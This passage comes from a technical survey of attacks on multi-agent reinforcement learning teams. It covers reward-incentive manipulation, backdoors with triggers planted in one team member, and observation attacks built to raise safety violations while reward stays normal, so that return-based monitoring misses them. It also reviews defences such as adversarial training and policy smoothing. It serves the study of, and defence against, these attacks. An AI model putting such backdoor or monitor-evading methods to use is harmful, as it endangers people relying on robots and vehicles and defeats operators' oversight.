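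The simulation does not test such a goal. Five agents moved around a 6 × 6 grid, and each lost reward for collisions and for its distance from its own destination. They trained for 200 episodes, with every agent connected to every other. Without an adversary, all five reached their destinations, but with one, only the adversary did. The critics were neural networks, so the attack worked outside the theorem's linear case. But the adversary's reward depended on the others only through collisions and gave them no reason to go anywhere in particular. The result shows that the others stopped pursuing their own goals. It would have been much clearer whether the adversary could direct them if its reward had depended on where they went.

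### Agents that pay one another

Some learning methods let agents send each other rewards to encourage cooperation, which gives a malicious participant another way to influence the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PIMbot*, attack such methods in *social dilemmas*, where each agent has its own reward and what is best for one may be bad for the group. These are not fully cooperative teams. Agent $j$ learns from

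$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \ne j} r^j_{\eta^i},$$

the reward from the task plus the incentives that the others have learned to give. The adversary can manipulate the incentives, choose its own actions to influence the outcome, or do both.

The main test is an "escape room" for simulated wheeled robots. A robot gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door and loses 1 for moving, but the door opens only while a certain number of others hold a lever. In one experiment, the adversary ignored all the incentives it received but kept sending its own. It earned more reward than the others, and the group also learned the task faster, in 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots and in 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. An experimenter looking only for lost reward would therefore have recorded the manipulation as an improvement. Li and colleagues explain that the others had something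 stable to adapt to because the adversary didn't respond to their incentives.

Other methods could stop the team from completing the task. When the adversary sent a constant incentive of 50, far more than the task's maximum reward, the other robots had little reason to learn the task, and their success rate fell almost to zero. When the adversary stood still, the result depended on whether the team could spare a robot. A team of four still succeeded if two robots had to hold the lever, because two could hold it while a third left, but it failed if three had to hold it.

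PIMbot's adaptive controller combines these methods according to the outcome the attacker selects, either a higher reward for the adversary or disruption of the group. One objective is to increase the gap between the adversary's reward and the other agents' average reward, minus a penalty for the incentives. The other is to raise or lower the group's total reward, as the attacker chooses. At each update, the controller calculates a change to the adversary for each objective, then weights the two changes so that, where possible, the combined step serves both.

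In the escape room, the controller raised the adversary's reward above the others'. In its disruptive mode, it also defeated Reciprocators, a more recent method for encouraging cooperation. Success fell from around 90% to below 10% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 80–90% to almost zero in the stag hunt, where every agent must take part to catch the stag.

The stag hunt result is weak evidence of what the controller can do, because a single agent that always refused to take part would have the same effect. The escape room with a spare robot is a better test. There the controller kept the group's success rate below 30%, whereas a robot that only stood still had not stopped the group. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment with the idle robot used a different learning method. The attacker also cannot specify what the other robots should do, only who should benefit or whether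 the group should fail.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker trains into an agent and that appears only after a particular signal, called the trigger. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor into one member of a cooperative team to try to make the whole team fail. The attacker might be a participant who retrains their own agent, or a contractor whom the team's owner hired to do the training.

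The attacker starts from a team that has already learned its task and retrains one agent while the others stay fixed. In most episodes, this agent earns the normal reward. For a limited period after the trigger, it earns

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r^{\mathrm{FS}}_t + \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{AD}}_t .$$

The first term is high when the teammates' next observations are close to a "failure" observation, meaning the one that followed the lowest reward in recorded play. The second is the number of teammates whose next action differs from what it would have been if the agent had acted normally. To calculate it, the attacker runs the simulator forward with the agent's normal action, rewinds it, and runs it again with the malicious action. Because both terms depend on what happens to the teammates, the agent learns to influence them rather than just stop contributing.

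Fang and colleagues tested the attack in StarCraft on teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. VDN is a simpler method related to QMIX that adds up the agents' individual values. Each cell lists the win rates for VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, in that order.

| Battle | Original team | Backdoor inactive | Backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines a side | 97.4 / 98.3 / 97.5% | 95.5 / 95.2 / 94.1% | 0 / 0 / 13.2% |
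| 8 Marines a side | 95.6 / 96.8 / 97.5% | 93.7 / 93.5 / 91.6% | 3.1 / 4.6 / 18.4% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 95.1 / 95.9 / 97.9% | 93.6 / 92.8 / 90.8% | 4.3 / 1.9 / 16.7% |

The malicious phase lasted only 20 steps in the battles between Marines and 40 in the mixed one. Some of the damage presumably comes from losing a fighter, especially in a team of three, but the teammates' behavior also changed. In replays, the agent with the backdoor left the main fight, stayed where its teammates could see it and drew some of them into bad positions. The team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, attacked less and moved more. In Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten fleeing ones, the other agents' rewards fell during the malicious phase and most did not recover quickly afterwards, because the agents were by then in the wrong places.

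BLAST is a reward-degradation attack that begins during training. An attacker could also use its formula to steer a team by replacing the failure observation with one from a situation of their choosing, such as all the units standing in one corner. Fang and colleagues did not test this.

Some backdoors make a single agent perform a behaviour chosen by the attacker. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker picks a target action that the agent should take whenever the trigger appears. The attacker changes the training rewards so that this action is always the best response to the trigger, and so that the agent's choices at those moments do not affect the reward it can get the rest of the time. An agent that learns perfectly will then take the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise do its normal job as well as before. To steer a team this way, an attacker could train a different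 target action into each member, but all of them would have to detect the trigger at the same step. Each member could fail independently, leaving some taking their target actions while others act normally, as in attacks on deployed robots.

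## Unsafe behaviour while reward stays normal

An operator who monitors only return will not notice a backdoor until its trigger appears. The operator will also miss some attacks on deployed agents while they are under way, because the agents break safety rules more often but still earn their usual reward or more.

### Reward and safety cost as separate quantities

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn as much reward as they can within limits on their safety cost. For a team, Zhu and colleagues write this as a constrained Markov game:

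$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^i(\pi) \le c^i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $J_R$ is the team's expected return, $J_C^i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted safety cost, and $c^i$ is the limit on that cost. Each agent's cost depends on the whole team's actions, so a vehicle that brakes suddenly can cause a violation by the vehicle behind it.

Agents trained this way give up some reward to stay within their limits, and an attack can restore that reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for single agents. It calls a policy *tempting* if it earns more than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. An attacker can therefore cause violations without measuring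 safety, by finding false observations that make an optimal safe agent earn more than usual.

An optimal safe policy also has no safety margin when tempting policies exist, because the agent can earn more by using any unused part of the cost limit. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5, one policy earns 100 at a cost of 4, and a tempting one earns 150 at a cost of 24. An agent that follows the tempting policy in 5% of episodes and the first policy in the rest earns 102.5 on average, at an expected cost of exactly 5.

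Liu and colleagues built two attacks on this analysis. The *max-cost* attack looks for false observations that lead the agent to actions with a high predicted safety cost. The *max-reward* attack does the same with predicted reward. They tested both on simulated robots, each controlled by one agent. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed and incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving a corridor. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for running in a circle but must stay within a region smaller than that circle. These are the results of the max-reward attack:

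| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 | 625.1 | 0.2 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 | 359.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 | 714.4 | 1.3 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 | 296.2 | 1.3 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 | 121.9 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 | 232.4 | 4.5 | 80.6 |

The reward rose in four tasks but fell by 34% and 83% in the other two. In those two, a test based on return would have detected a problem, but it would not have shown that the robots were leaving the safe region.

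Changing the agent's actions as much as possible is a poor way to cause safety violations. Liu and colleagues found that this *maximum-action-difference* attack lowered the reward but often failed to raise the safety cost. They suggest that a robot that performs badly may stay away from dangerous places. In Car-Circle, the attack was less effective than random noise.

### How the MinMax Attack works

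The *MinMax Attack*, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, extends these attacks to teams. It alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents after deployment to raise the team's total safety cost without reducing its return by more than a set tolerance, which is zero in the experiments.

An attacker who plans for each agent separately can go wrong, because the effect of several changed actions may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhu and colleagues call the difference *non-separable safety coupling*. If $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the rise in predicted cost when all the attacked agents change their actions, and $\Delta_i$ is the rise when only agent $i$ does, the coupling is

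$$\Delta_{\text{NSSC}} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \Delta_i .$$

Suppose two warehouse robots are waiting at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, and a collision counts as 1 unit of harm. Sending in either robot alone does no harm, but sending in both causes a collision, so the coupling is $1 - 0 = 1$. An attacker who assessed the robots separately would see no reason to send in either.

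Now suppose the two robots are carrying a shelf together and are about to turn left. If only one turns right, the shelf falls and the cost is 1. If both turn right, the shelf stays up and the cost is 0, so the coupling is $0 - (1 + 1) = -2$. An attacker who assessed each robot separately would make both turn right and cause no harm.

The MinMax Attack chooses the actions of all the attacked agents together. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best joint choice raises the predicted cost by at least the sum of the separate effects plus the coupling. That total is the combined effect of the separately chosen actions. Those actions are one of the possible joint choices, so the best joint choice must raise the predicted cost by at least as much, whether the coupling is positive or negative. In practice, the attacker uses gradient search, which may not find the best combination.

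The unattacked agents may also compensate for the attack, an effect Zhu and colleagues call *Cooperative Resistance*. In their argument, the team starts exactly at its safety limit, so if the attacked agents raise the predicted cost by 0.2, the others must lower it by about 0.2 to keep the team within the limit. The proof assumes that the other agents can affect the cost and choose the best permitted response. Deployed agents have fixed policies and don't work out a new best response, so the proof shows that a compensating response exists but not that the team will make it.

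To allow for such responses, the attacker chooses target actions $\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the attacked agents by solving

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}} \min_{\boldsymbol{\nu}} \; Q\big(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{M}}, \{a^j + \nu^j\}_{j \in \mathcal{U}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \nu^j \rVert_2 \le \alpha \sigma^j .$$

Here $a^j$ is the normal action of an unattacked agent $j$, $\nu^j$ is its compensating change, and $\sigma^j$ is the standard deviation of its actions. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much compensation the attacker expects. For each attacked agent, the attacker then uses gradients to find the permitted false observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target.

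One version, MinMax-C, uses the cost critic as $Q$, and the other, MinMax-R, uses the reward critic. Neither enforces the condition on the return, which Zhu and colleagues check afterwards by comparing average rewards.

### Results on four kinds of team

Zhu and colleagues attacked teams of six agents in the hand-manipulation and running tasks described earlier, and at a simulated road junction. They trained the teams with four algorithms. MAPPO-Lag and HASAC-Lag subtract a penalty for safety cost from the reward and increase the penalty when the cost exceeds its limit. MACPO restricts each update to policies estimated to keep the cost within the limit. WCMASAC penalises the cost in the worst cases instead of the average cost.

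The table shows results for the hand-manipulation task with three of the six agents under attack and $\epsilon = 0.06$. Each cell gives the safety cost, followed by the reward in brackets.

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Maximum action difference | Max-cost | MinMax-R | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 (618.7) | 0.0 (597.4) | 0.0 (614.7) | 18.6 (623.5) | 12.9 (653.1) | 21.4 (626.6) |
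| WCMASAC | 7.2 (632.9) | 8.1 (609.7) | 16.2 (626.0) | 20.8 (630.0) | 23.6 (660.5) | 26.3 (634.9) |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 (542.7) | 46.9 (501.9) | 39.7 (531.6) | 42.2 (546.8) | 50.1 (586.4) | 46.8 (552.4) |
| MACPO | 66.1 (526.3) | 128.8 (497.4) | 97.6 (507.3) | 122.6 (528.0) | 122.5 (567.2) | 129.8 (537.6) |

MAPPO-Lag is the clearest case of unsafe behaviour with normal reward. MinMax-C raised its safety cost from 0 to 21.4 while its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. Random noise and the maximum-action-difference attack left the cost at 0 and slightly lowered the reward. An operator who monitored only the reward would have been more concerned about the noise, which caused no violations, than about MinMax-C.

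For MACPO, the optimised attack MinMax-C was hardly more dangerous than random noise. MinMax-C raised the safety cost to 129.8 ± 41.5, and noise raised it to 128.8 ± 45.9. For HASAC-Lag, the costs were 46.8 under MinMax-C and 46.9 under noise. Noise lowered the reward by 5% for MACPO and 8% for HASAC-Lag, so the main advantage of optimisation was that it kept the reward normal. Neither team was very safe even without an attack, with costs of 66.1 for MACPO and 26.9 for HASAC-Lag.

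The improvement over the single-agent attacks is small too. For MAPPO-Lag, MinMax-C reached 21.4 ± 9.6 and the max-cost attack reached 18.6 ± 9.3. Zhu and colleagues ran paired tests of MinMax-C against max-cost and MinMax-R against max-reward, for each victim and with one, two or three agents attacked. The MinMax version had the higher average cost in all 24 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval included zero in seven. They did not include random noise in these tests.

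In the running task, MinMax-R caused the highest safety cost for all four victims. An attacker that used only the reward critic therefore caused more violations in this task than one that used the cost critic.

The experiments do not show how much the coupling between attacked agents matters, because the only test that isolates the choice of target actions had only one attacked vehicle at the junction. In that test, choosing a target action first and then searching for a false observation still raised the cost more than optimising the observation directly. The attack worked best when it accounted for a moderate response from the other vehicles, with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.06.

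### Upper bounds on the damage

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on what an attack can do. If an attacker alters the observations of $m$ agents by at most $\epsilon$ for one step, the expected discounted safety cost rises by at most

$$2m^2\epsilon L_{\max}\, c_{\text{ind}} \left(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L_{\max}$ measures how sharply an agent's action probabilities can change with its observation, $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits how much one agent's action can affect the cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. The bound doubles if $\epsilon$ doubles and is nine times as large for three attacked agents as for one.

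The one-step bound is quadratic in $m$ because it multiplies two worst cases. Altering $m$ observations shifts the joint policy by up to $m$ times as much as altering one, and changing $m$ actions changes the predicted cost by up to $m$ times as much as changing one. The bound is valid but looser than necessary. Under the same assumptions, replacing the agents' normal policies with the attacked ones one at a time gives a bound linear in $m$, because each replacement adds at most the bound for a single agent. The quadratic bound is therefore not evidence that the damage grows quadratically.

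The published bound for an attack that lasts a whole episode has an extra term proportional to $m^3\epsilon^2$, because the attacked team gradually moves into situations it would not normally visit.

An upper bound rules out greater damage but doesn't show that any attack can cause that much. It can also be too loose to rule out anything. With $m = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.06$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and $L_{\max}$ and $c_{\text{ind}}$ both set to 1 for illustration, the one-step bound is about 107, but if the team's cost is at most 1 per step, its total discounted cost can't exceed 100.

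The measured costs grew more slowly than the bound. When the number of attacked agents rose from one to three, the cost that MinMax-C added rose from 8.3 to 21.4 for MAPPO-Lag (a factor of 2.6) and from 40.4 to 63.7 for MACPO (a factor of 1.6). A larger $\epsilon$ did not always help the attack. Against WCMASAC, with two or three agents under attack, both versions did best at an $\epsilon$ of around 0.06.

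### Attackers without white-box access

The MinMax Attack needs the full state as well as white-box access to the policies and the critic, which is a lot to assume of an attacker. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train substitute networks, but they leave this for future work.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* includes an attack based on safe recordings that makes a single agent behave unsafely while its reward stays close to normal. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes and a matching simulator to practise in. In a driving simulation, the attack raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

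A drone task in the same study is a less clear example of normal reward. As the attack budget grew, the safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14 and the return rose from 829.0 to 963.9. But the drone's return was 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew this would still have noticed a drop of 15%.

### Whether a better reward would be enough

One could object that these results only show that the rewards were badly designed. If violations are bad, the reward should penalise them, and any attack that caused them would then lower the return.

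This has some theoretical support. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward function can express any goal whose preferences meet five conditions. Some of these conditions are hard to dispute, such as the requirement that preferences not form a cycle. Also, by definition, no attack can raise the return of a policy that is already optimal for its reward.

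However, one of the five conditions, continuity, requires the designer to trade safety off against everything else. Suppose a designer prefers a fast, safe trip to a slow, safe one, and prefers either to a crash. Continuity then requires some probability of a crash at which the designer is indifferent between gambling on the fast trip and taking the slow one. If the designer would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, no reward of this kind can express their goal.

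The size of the penalty also determines what an operator sees. The next table shows the MAPPO-Lag results with three attacked agents after subtracting $\lambda$ times the safety cost from the reward. The policies stay the same, although a team trained with a different penalty would behave differently.

| $\lambda$ | No attack | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 618.7 | 626.6 | 653.1 |
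| 1 | 618.7 | 605.2 | 640.2 |
| 10 | 618.7 | 412.6 | 524.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the combined score falls by 2% under MinMax-C, which is easy to miss when the reward varies by ±37.3. Under MinMax-R, the combined score still rises. With $\lambda = 10$, both attacks are obvious. The objection is therefore right that a heavy enough penalty would reveal these attacks, but the designer has to choose the weight in advance.

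Sometimes no penalty weight makes the best permitted behaviour score highest. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, proves this with a small optimisation problem. As a simpler example, suppose a vehicle can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, for a reward of 0, 4 or 10 and a safety cost of 0, 1 or 2, with a limit of 1 on the safety cost of each trip. Medium speed is the best permitted choice, but it beats driving slowly only if the weight is below 4 and beats driving fast only if the weight is above 6, so no weight selects it. A steep penalty that applied only above the limit would work, but this amounts to writing the constraint into the reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the related point that many problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

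The rewards that researchers use are also far from complete. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions. Its checks include whether a reward omits an outcome that matters and how much risk it tolerates. For example, suppose a car earns 10 for arriving, loses 90 for crashing and earns 0 for staying parked. This reward penalises crashes, but it ranks a car that crashes on 9% of its trips above one that stays parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, apart from the manual checks Knox and colleagues proposed.

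A better reward would expose some attacks, but a safety test can't assume that the reward is complete. Recording safety cost separately helps even if the reward already includes it, because the operator can then see which of the two has changed.

### Vehicle fleets

The junction in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues has no traffic lights, and six vehicles have to negotiate their way across. The safety cost is based on *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two vehicles would meet at their current velocities:

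$$c_t = k \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[d_{ij,t} \le d_{\text{safe}}]\, \max(0,\ \tau_{\text{safe}} - \text{TTC}_{ij,t}).$$

Only pairs of vehicles closer than $d_{\text{safe}}$ count toward the cost, and $k$ is a scaling factor. With a threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ of 3 seconds, two nearby vehicles that are 2 seconds from colliding add $k$ to the cost, and two that are half a second from colliding add $2.5k$. If the vehicles brake in time and still arrive as usual, a reward for progress may not change. A test based on return would then miss that vehicles in the fleet had started to cross half a second from colliding.

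The same test would find many actual collisions. In the traffic simulation described earlier, where an attacker altered the messages between vehicles, the reward fell sharply as collisions increased.

However, a self-driving car can complete more trips than another and still crash more often. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) compared ways of training a single car to withstand attacks. When the attacker could alter the car's observations at every step, one method had a collision rate 26.83% lower than another's but also a success rate 6.5% lower, so choosing by success rate alone would have favoured the method with more collisions.

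Collision counts leave out other dangers. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) used an adversarial vehicle to test two driving agents that shared a road. It trained the adversary once with a reward based on collisions and once with one based on off-road steering. It recorded collisions with vehicles, collisions with other objects, off-road steering and the time until the first collision. Only the off-road measure would reveal a vehicle that left an empty road without hitting anything.

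### Traffic signals and power networks

In the traffic-signal attack by Qu and colleagues, 30 of the 493 vehicles in a simulation of Monaco could each pretend to be up to ten vehicles. The other vehicles waited 62.7% longer on average, and their journeys took 13.3% longer. Qu and colleagues found this by measuring waiting and travel times separately for the two groups.

An average over all real vehicles would also have revealed the delay, since 94% of them were not colluding, but it would not have shown who gained. An average based on the vehicles' own reports could hide much of the delay. If each of the 30 colluding vehicles claimed to be ten, they would make up 300 of the 763 reported vehicles, or 39%, and their short waits would pull the average down. The harm here is lost time, which becomes a safety problem if an ambulance is delayed.

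In power networks, a single score can combine very different kinds of harm. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) used an adversary that disconnected power lines to test single agents that had done well in grid-control competitions. On its scale, 0 is the score for taking no action when there is no attack, and 100 is for fully optimising the flow of power. A lower score means worse control, but the problem could be wasted energy or an overloaded line.

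*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026), which also studies a single agent, considers both voltage stability and network efficiency under white-box attacks. These two can conflict. Suppose the reward counts only the energy lost in the wires. Equipment that draws constant power needs less current at a higher voltage, and the losses depend on the square of the current. An attack that pushed the voltage 8% too high would cut these losses by about 14%, so the reward would rise while the equipment was at risk. Counting places where the voltage is outside its permitted range would reveal the attack. The average voltage might not, because a place 8% above normal and another 8% below cancel out.

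### What to measure beside return

A test can report total safety cost as well as reward, but this total can fall when an attack ends episodes early. In one drone task in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of steps with a violation from 9% to 26% and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. At the larger budgets, the total cost per episode fell because the drone flew for fewer steps. A test should therefore also report the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early.

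The same study dealt with this problem in a test on a small physical car by counting all the steps that remained when the car left the track as violations. The car left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after about 93 of 300 steps, and in none of the 20 runs without an attack. The car was rewarded mostly for speed, so leaving the track that early would also have lost it most of its return.

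A safety cost, like a reward, can be incomplete. In the study's driving simulation, the cost covered only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but did not add to the cost. Reporting each safety rule separately makes such gaps easier to notice.

A team's total cost may not show which agent is in danger. If each of six agents has a limit of 10, a total cost of 21.4 is within the limits when they share it equally, but it is more than twice the limit for one agent that incurs all of it. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that a team of drones can also become unsafe while every drone functions normally by its own standards, for instance because two fly too close together. The paper reports no experiments, but the same thing happens whenever two robots each have good reason to enter an aisle and meet in the middle. A test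 therefore needs to measure relations between agents, such as the smallest distance between any two, as well as each agent's costs.

Averages over episodes can mislead in a similar way. An average cost of 21.4 could mean about 21 violations in every episode, or 214 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Reporting the worst episodes and how soon the first violation occurs distinguishes these cases.

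Finally, each of these measures needs a comparison with random noise of the same size. Without that comparison, the rise in MACPO's safety cost from 66.1 to 129.8 would suggest a sophisticated attack, even though random noise had almost the same effect.

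## Which defences carry over from one kind of attack to the other

Measuring safety separately from return can reveal an attack but does not stop it. Most defences that make agents harder to attack aim to preserve return, so they may fail against an attacker who wants a particular behaviour. Policy smoothing limits changes in behaviour whatever the attacker wants. In tests on single agents, it has helped against both kinds of attack, though it often somewhat reduces normal performance.

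### Defences that protect return

*Adversarial training* exposes an agent to attacks while it learns. In ATLA, the agent and a simulated attacker take turns training. The attacker learns which false observations lower the agent's return most, and the agent then learns to maximise its return despite them. PA-ATLA works the same way but uses the PA-AD attack. WocaR estimates the worst possible return directly, without a simulated attacker. It also smooths the policy in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

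*Regret minimisation* is meant to reduce the gap between an agent's return without an attack and its return under attack. Suppose one policy earns 100 normally and 60 under attack, while another earns 65 and 55. Adversarial training would select the first because it earns more under attack, whereas regret minimisation would select the second because the attack lowers its return by 10 rather than 40.

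*Certified defences* come with a proof that the return cannot fall below a certain level under any attack within the budget.

All three approaches judge an attack by the victim's reward, so they don't help against an attack that leaves that reward intact. When Yamabe and colleagues made a moderately fast HalfCheetah run faster, its reward rose from 2,178 to 4,023. A certificate that the return would stay above 2,000 would still have held. They also describe a defence that prepares several policies and switches between them according to the rewards from earlier episodes, but the higher rewards under this attack would not have triggered a switch.

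Other defences try to reconstruct the true observation from the altered one before passing it to the policy. They use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise. This reconstruction should not depend on the attacker's goal. Yamabe and colleagues suggest combining it with their own method but did not test the combination. It also adds computation before every action.

### Limiting changes in behaviour

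Policy smoothing penalises an agent during training if a permitted false observation would change its actions. SA-PPO, the standard version for single agents, uses the penalty

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big),$$

the largest divergence between the agent's normal response in state $s$ and its response to any false observation within the budget.

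The warehouse robot from the earlier example enters an aisle with probability 0.9 when it looks clear and 0.05 when it looks occupied. The divergence between these responses is 2.38. If smoothing changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.5, the divergence would fall to 0.08, and an attacker who hid an obstacle would have much less effect. But the robot would enter half of all occupied aisles even without an attack. Smoothing causes this problem only where a small change in the observation should change the action. If clear and occupied aisles look different enough, no permitted false observation turns one into the other, and the penalty does not apply.

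Earlier theory showed that smoothing limits how much return an attack can take away. Yamabe and colleagues prove that smoothing also limits how far an attacker can advance any other goal. They use the result in *Time-Discounted Robust Training*, which they describe as the first defence designed specifically for targeted-behaviour attacks.

### The theorem behind time-discounted training

Let $R^\dagger$ be the attacker's reward function, with values between 0 and $\bar{R}$. The attacker's gain $G$ is the average of $R^\dagger$ under attack minus its average without an attack. In the proof, step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in these averages, so the weights add up to 1. The theorem states that

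$$G^2 \le \frac{2\bar{R}^2}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\delta_0 + \gamma\,\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\big),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's normal response and its response under attack at step $t$. The expectation is over the states that the victim would be in at that step if nobody attacked.

The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker can gain only by changing how often the victim takes each action in each state. The gain is therefore at most $\bar{R}$ times the total change in these frequencies.
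2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total change to the square root of twice the divergence between the two sets of frequencies.
3. The environment responds to a given action in the same way with or without an attack, so all of that divergence must come from changes in the victim's actions. Adding up the changes at each step gives the right-hand side.

The result depends on the attacker's reward function only through that function's largest value, so a defender can reduce the right-hand side without knowing what the attacker wants.

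Early steps count for more because their effects last longer. Changing an action at step $t$ can affect every later step, and the weights of the steps from $t$ onwards make up a fraction $\gamma^t$ of the total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a change at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

This weighting assumes the attacker discounts too. An attacker who only wants a vehicle to stop at the last junction of its route may not care how late that happens. The theorem still holds for such a target, but the discounted gain is a poor measure of the attacker's success, and training based on it does little to protect the last junction.

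The bound is also too loose to serve as a guarantee. If the divergence is the same at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rules something out only when the divergence is below 0.00005. Tracking the weights in the proof exactly removes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and raises this threshold to 0.005, which is still strict. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no certified guarantee. In practice, the theorem is useful for showing what training should reduce.

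### The training objective

The defender trains the policy to minimise

$$-J_R(\pi) + \lambda \max_{\nu} \sum_{s_t \in \mathcal{D}} \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, (\pi \circ \nu)(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a batch of recorded states, each stored with the step at which it occurred. The first term rewards the agent for doing its own task well. The second penalises sensitivity to false observations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, this would be uniform smoothing.

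The agent uses one policy for all steps and does not receive the step number as an input. Training gives more weight to smoothness in states that tend to occur early. Finding the worst false observation exactly would take too long, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the divergence over all permitted observations. The defender has to choose this permitted set without knowing the attacker's real budget.

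Training an arm on the window-closing task took about 4.5 hours, compared with 2.2 hours without a defence, 3.8 with uniform smoothing and 7.8 with ATLA.

### Results on single agents

Yamabe and colleagues tested the defences on the ten opposite Meta-World tasks described earlier. The table shows the reward for the target behaviour under the most successful of six attacks, so lower numbers mean better protection.

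| Target behaviour | No defence | ATLA | Regret minimisation | Uniform smoothing | Time-discounted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,261 | 485 | 482 |
| open window | 566 | 586 | 501 | 272 | 254 |
| close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,588 | 4 | 4,860 |
| open drawer | 1,556 | 1,158 | 736 | 403 | 378 |
| close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 2,235 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 4,254 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
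| press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 2,375 | 1,888 | 1,928 or 4,067 |
| pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 1,086 | 10 | 7 |
| lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 712 | 478 | 487 |
| unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,743 | 787 | 691 |

The first arm was almost as easy to steer with adversarial training as with no defence. Both kinds of smoothing cut the attacker's reward for closing the window to about 480. With time-discounted smoothing, random noise alone produced a reward of 422, so the best attack achieved little more than noise.

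ATLA greatly reduced the attacker's reward for pulling the handle and halved it for locking the door, but it made the arm easier to steer in both faucet tasks. Regret minimisation lowered the attacker's reward in nine of the ten tasks, often only slightly. That method had no public code, so Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description.

In their presentation of the work, Yamabe and colleagues describe adversarial training as ineffective in this setting. ATLA may optimise the wrong quantity, but that can't fully explain the window result. An arm that earns 4,270 for closing a window must usually have closed it, and so failed at its own task of opening it. A defence that protected the arm's return on its own task would have prevented this. ATLA trains against particular simulated attackers, and the arm had apparently not learned to resist an attacker that led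 it along a different path.

The entry for pressing the handle has two numbers because the published results are inconsistent. The summary lists 1,928 as the highest attack reward, but the full results include an SA-RL attack that earned 4,067. If the larger number is correct, time-discounted smoothing failed on two of the ten tasks.

Time-discounted smoothing failed to stop attackers from making the arm close the drawer. The attacker's reward was 4,860, almost the same as the 4,868 earned by a policy trained to close drawers. The weaker smoothing of late steps is probably not the cause, because an arm that resisted at first and gave way later would have earned the attacker less. Uniform smoothing stopped the attack completely, but it reduced the arm's reward for its own task from 4,714 without a defence to 2,156. Changing the smoothing strength $\lambda$ did not solve the problem. Weaker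 uniform smoothing brought the arm's normal reward back up to 4,129 but allowed the attack to succeed again, and time-discounted smoothing failed at all five strengths tested.

### The cost of smoothing

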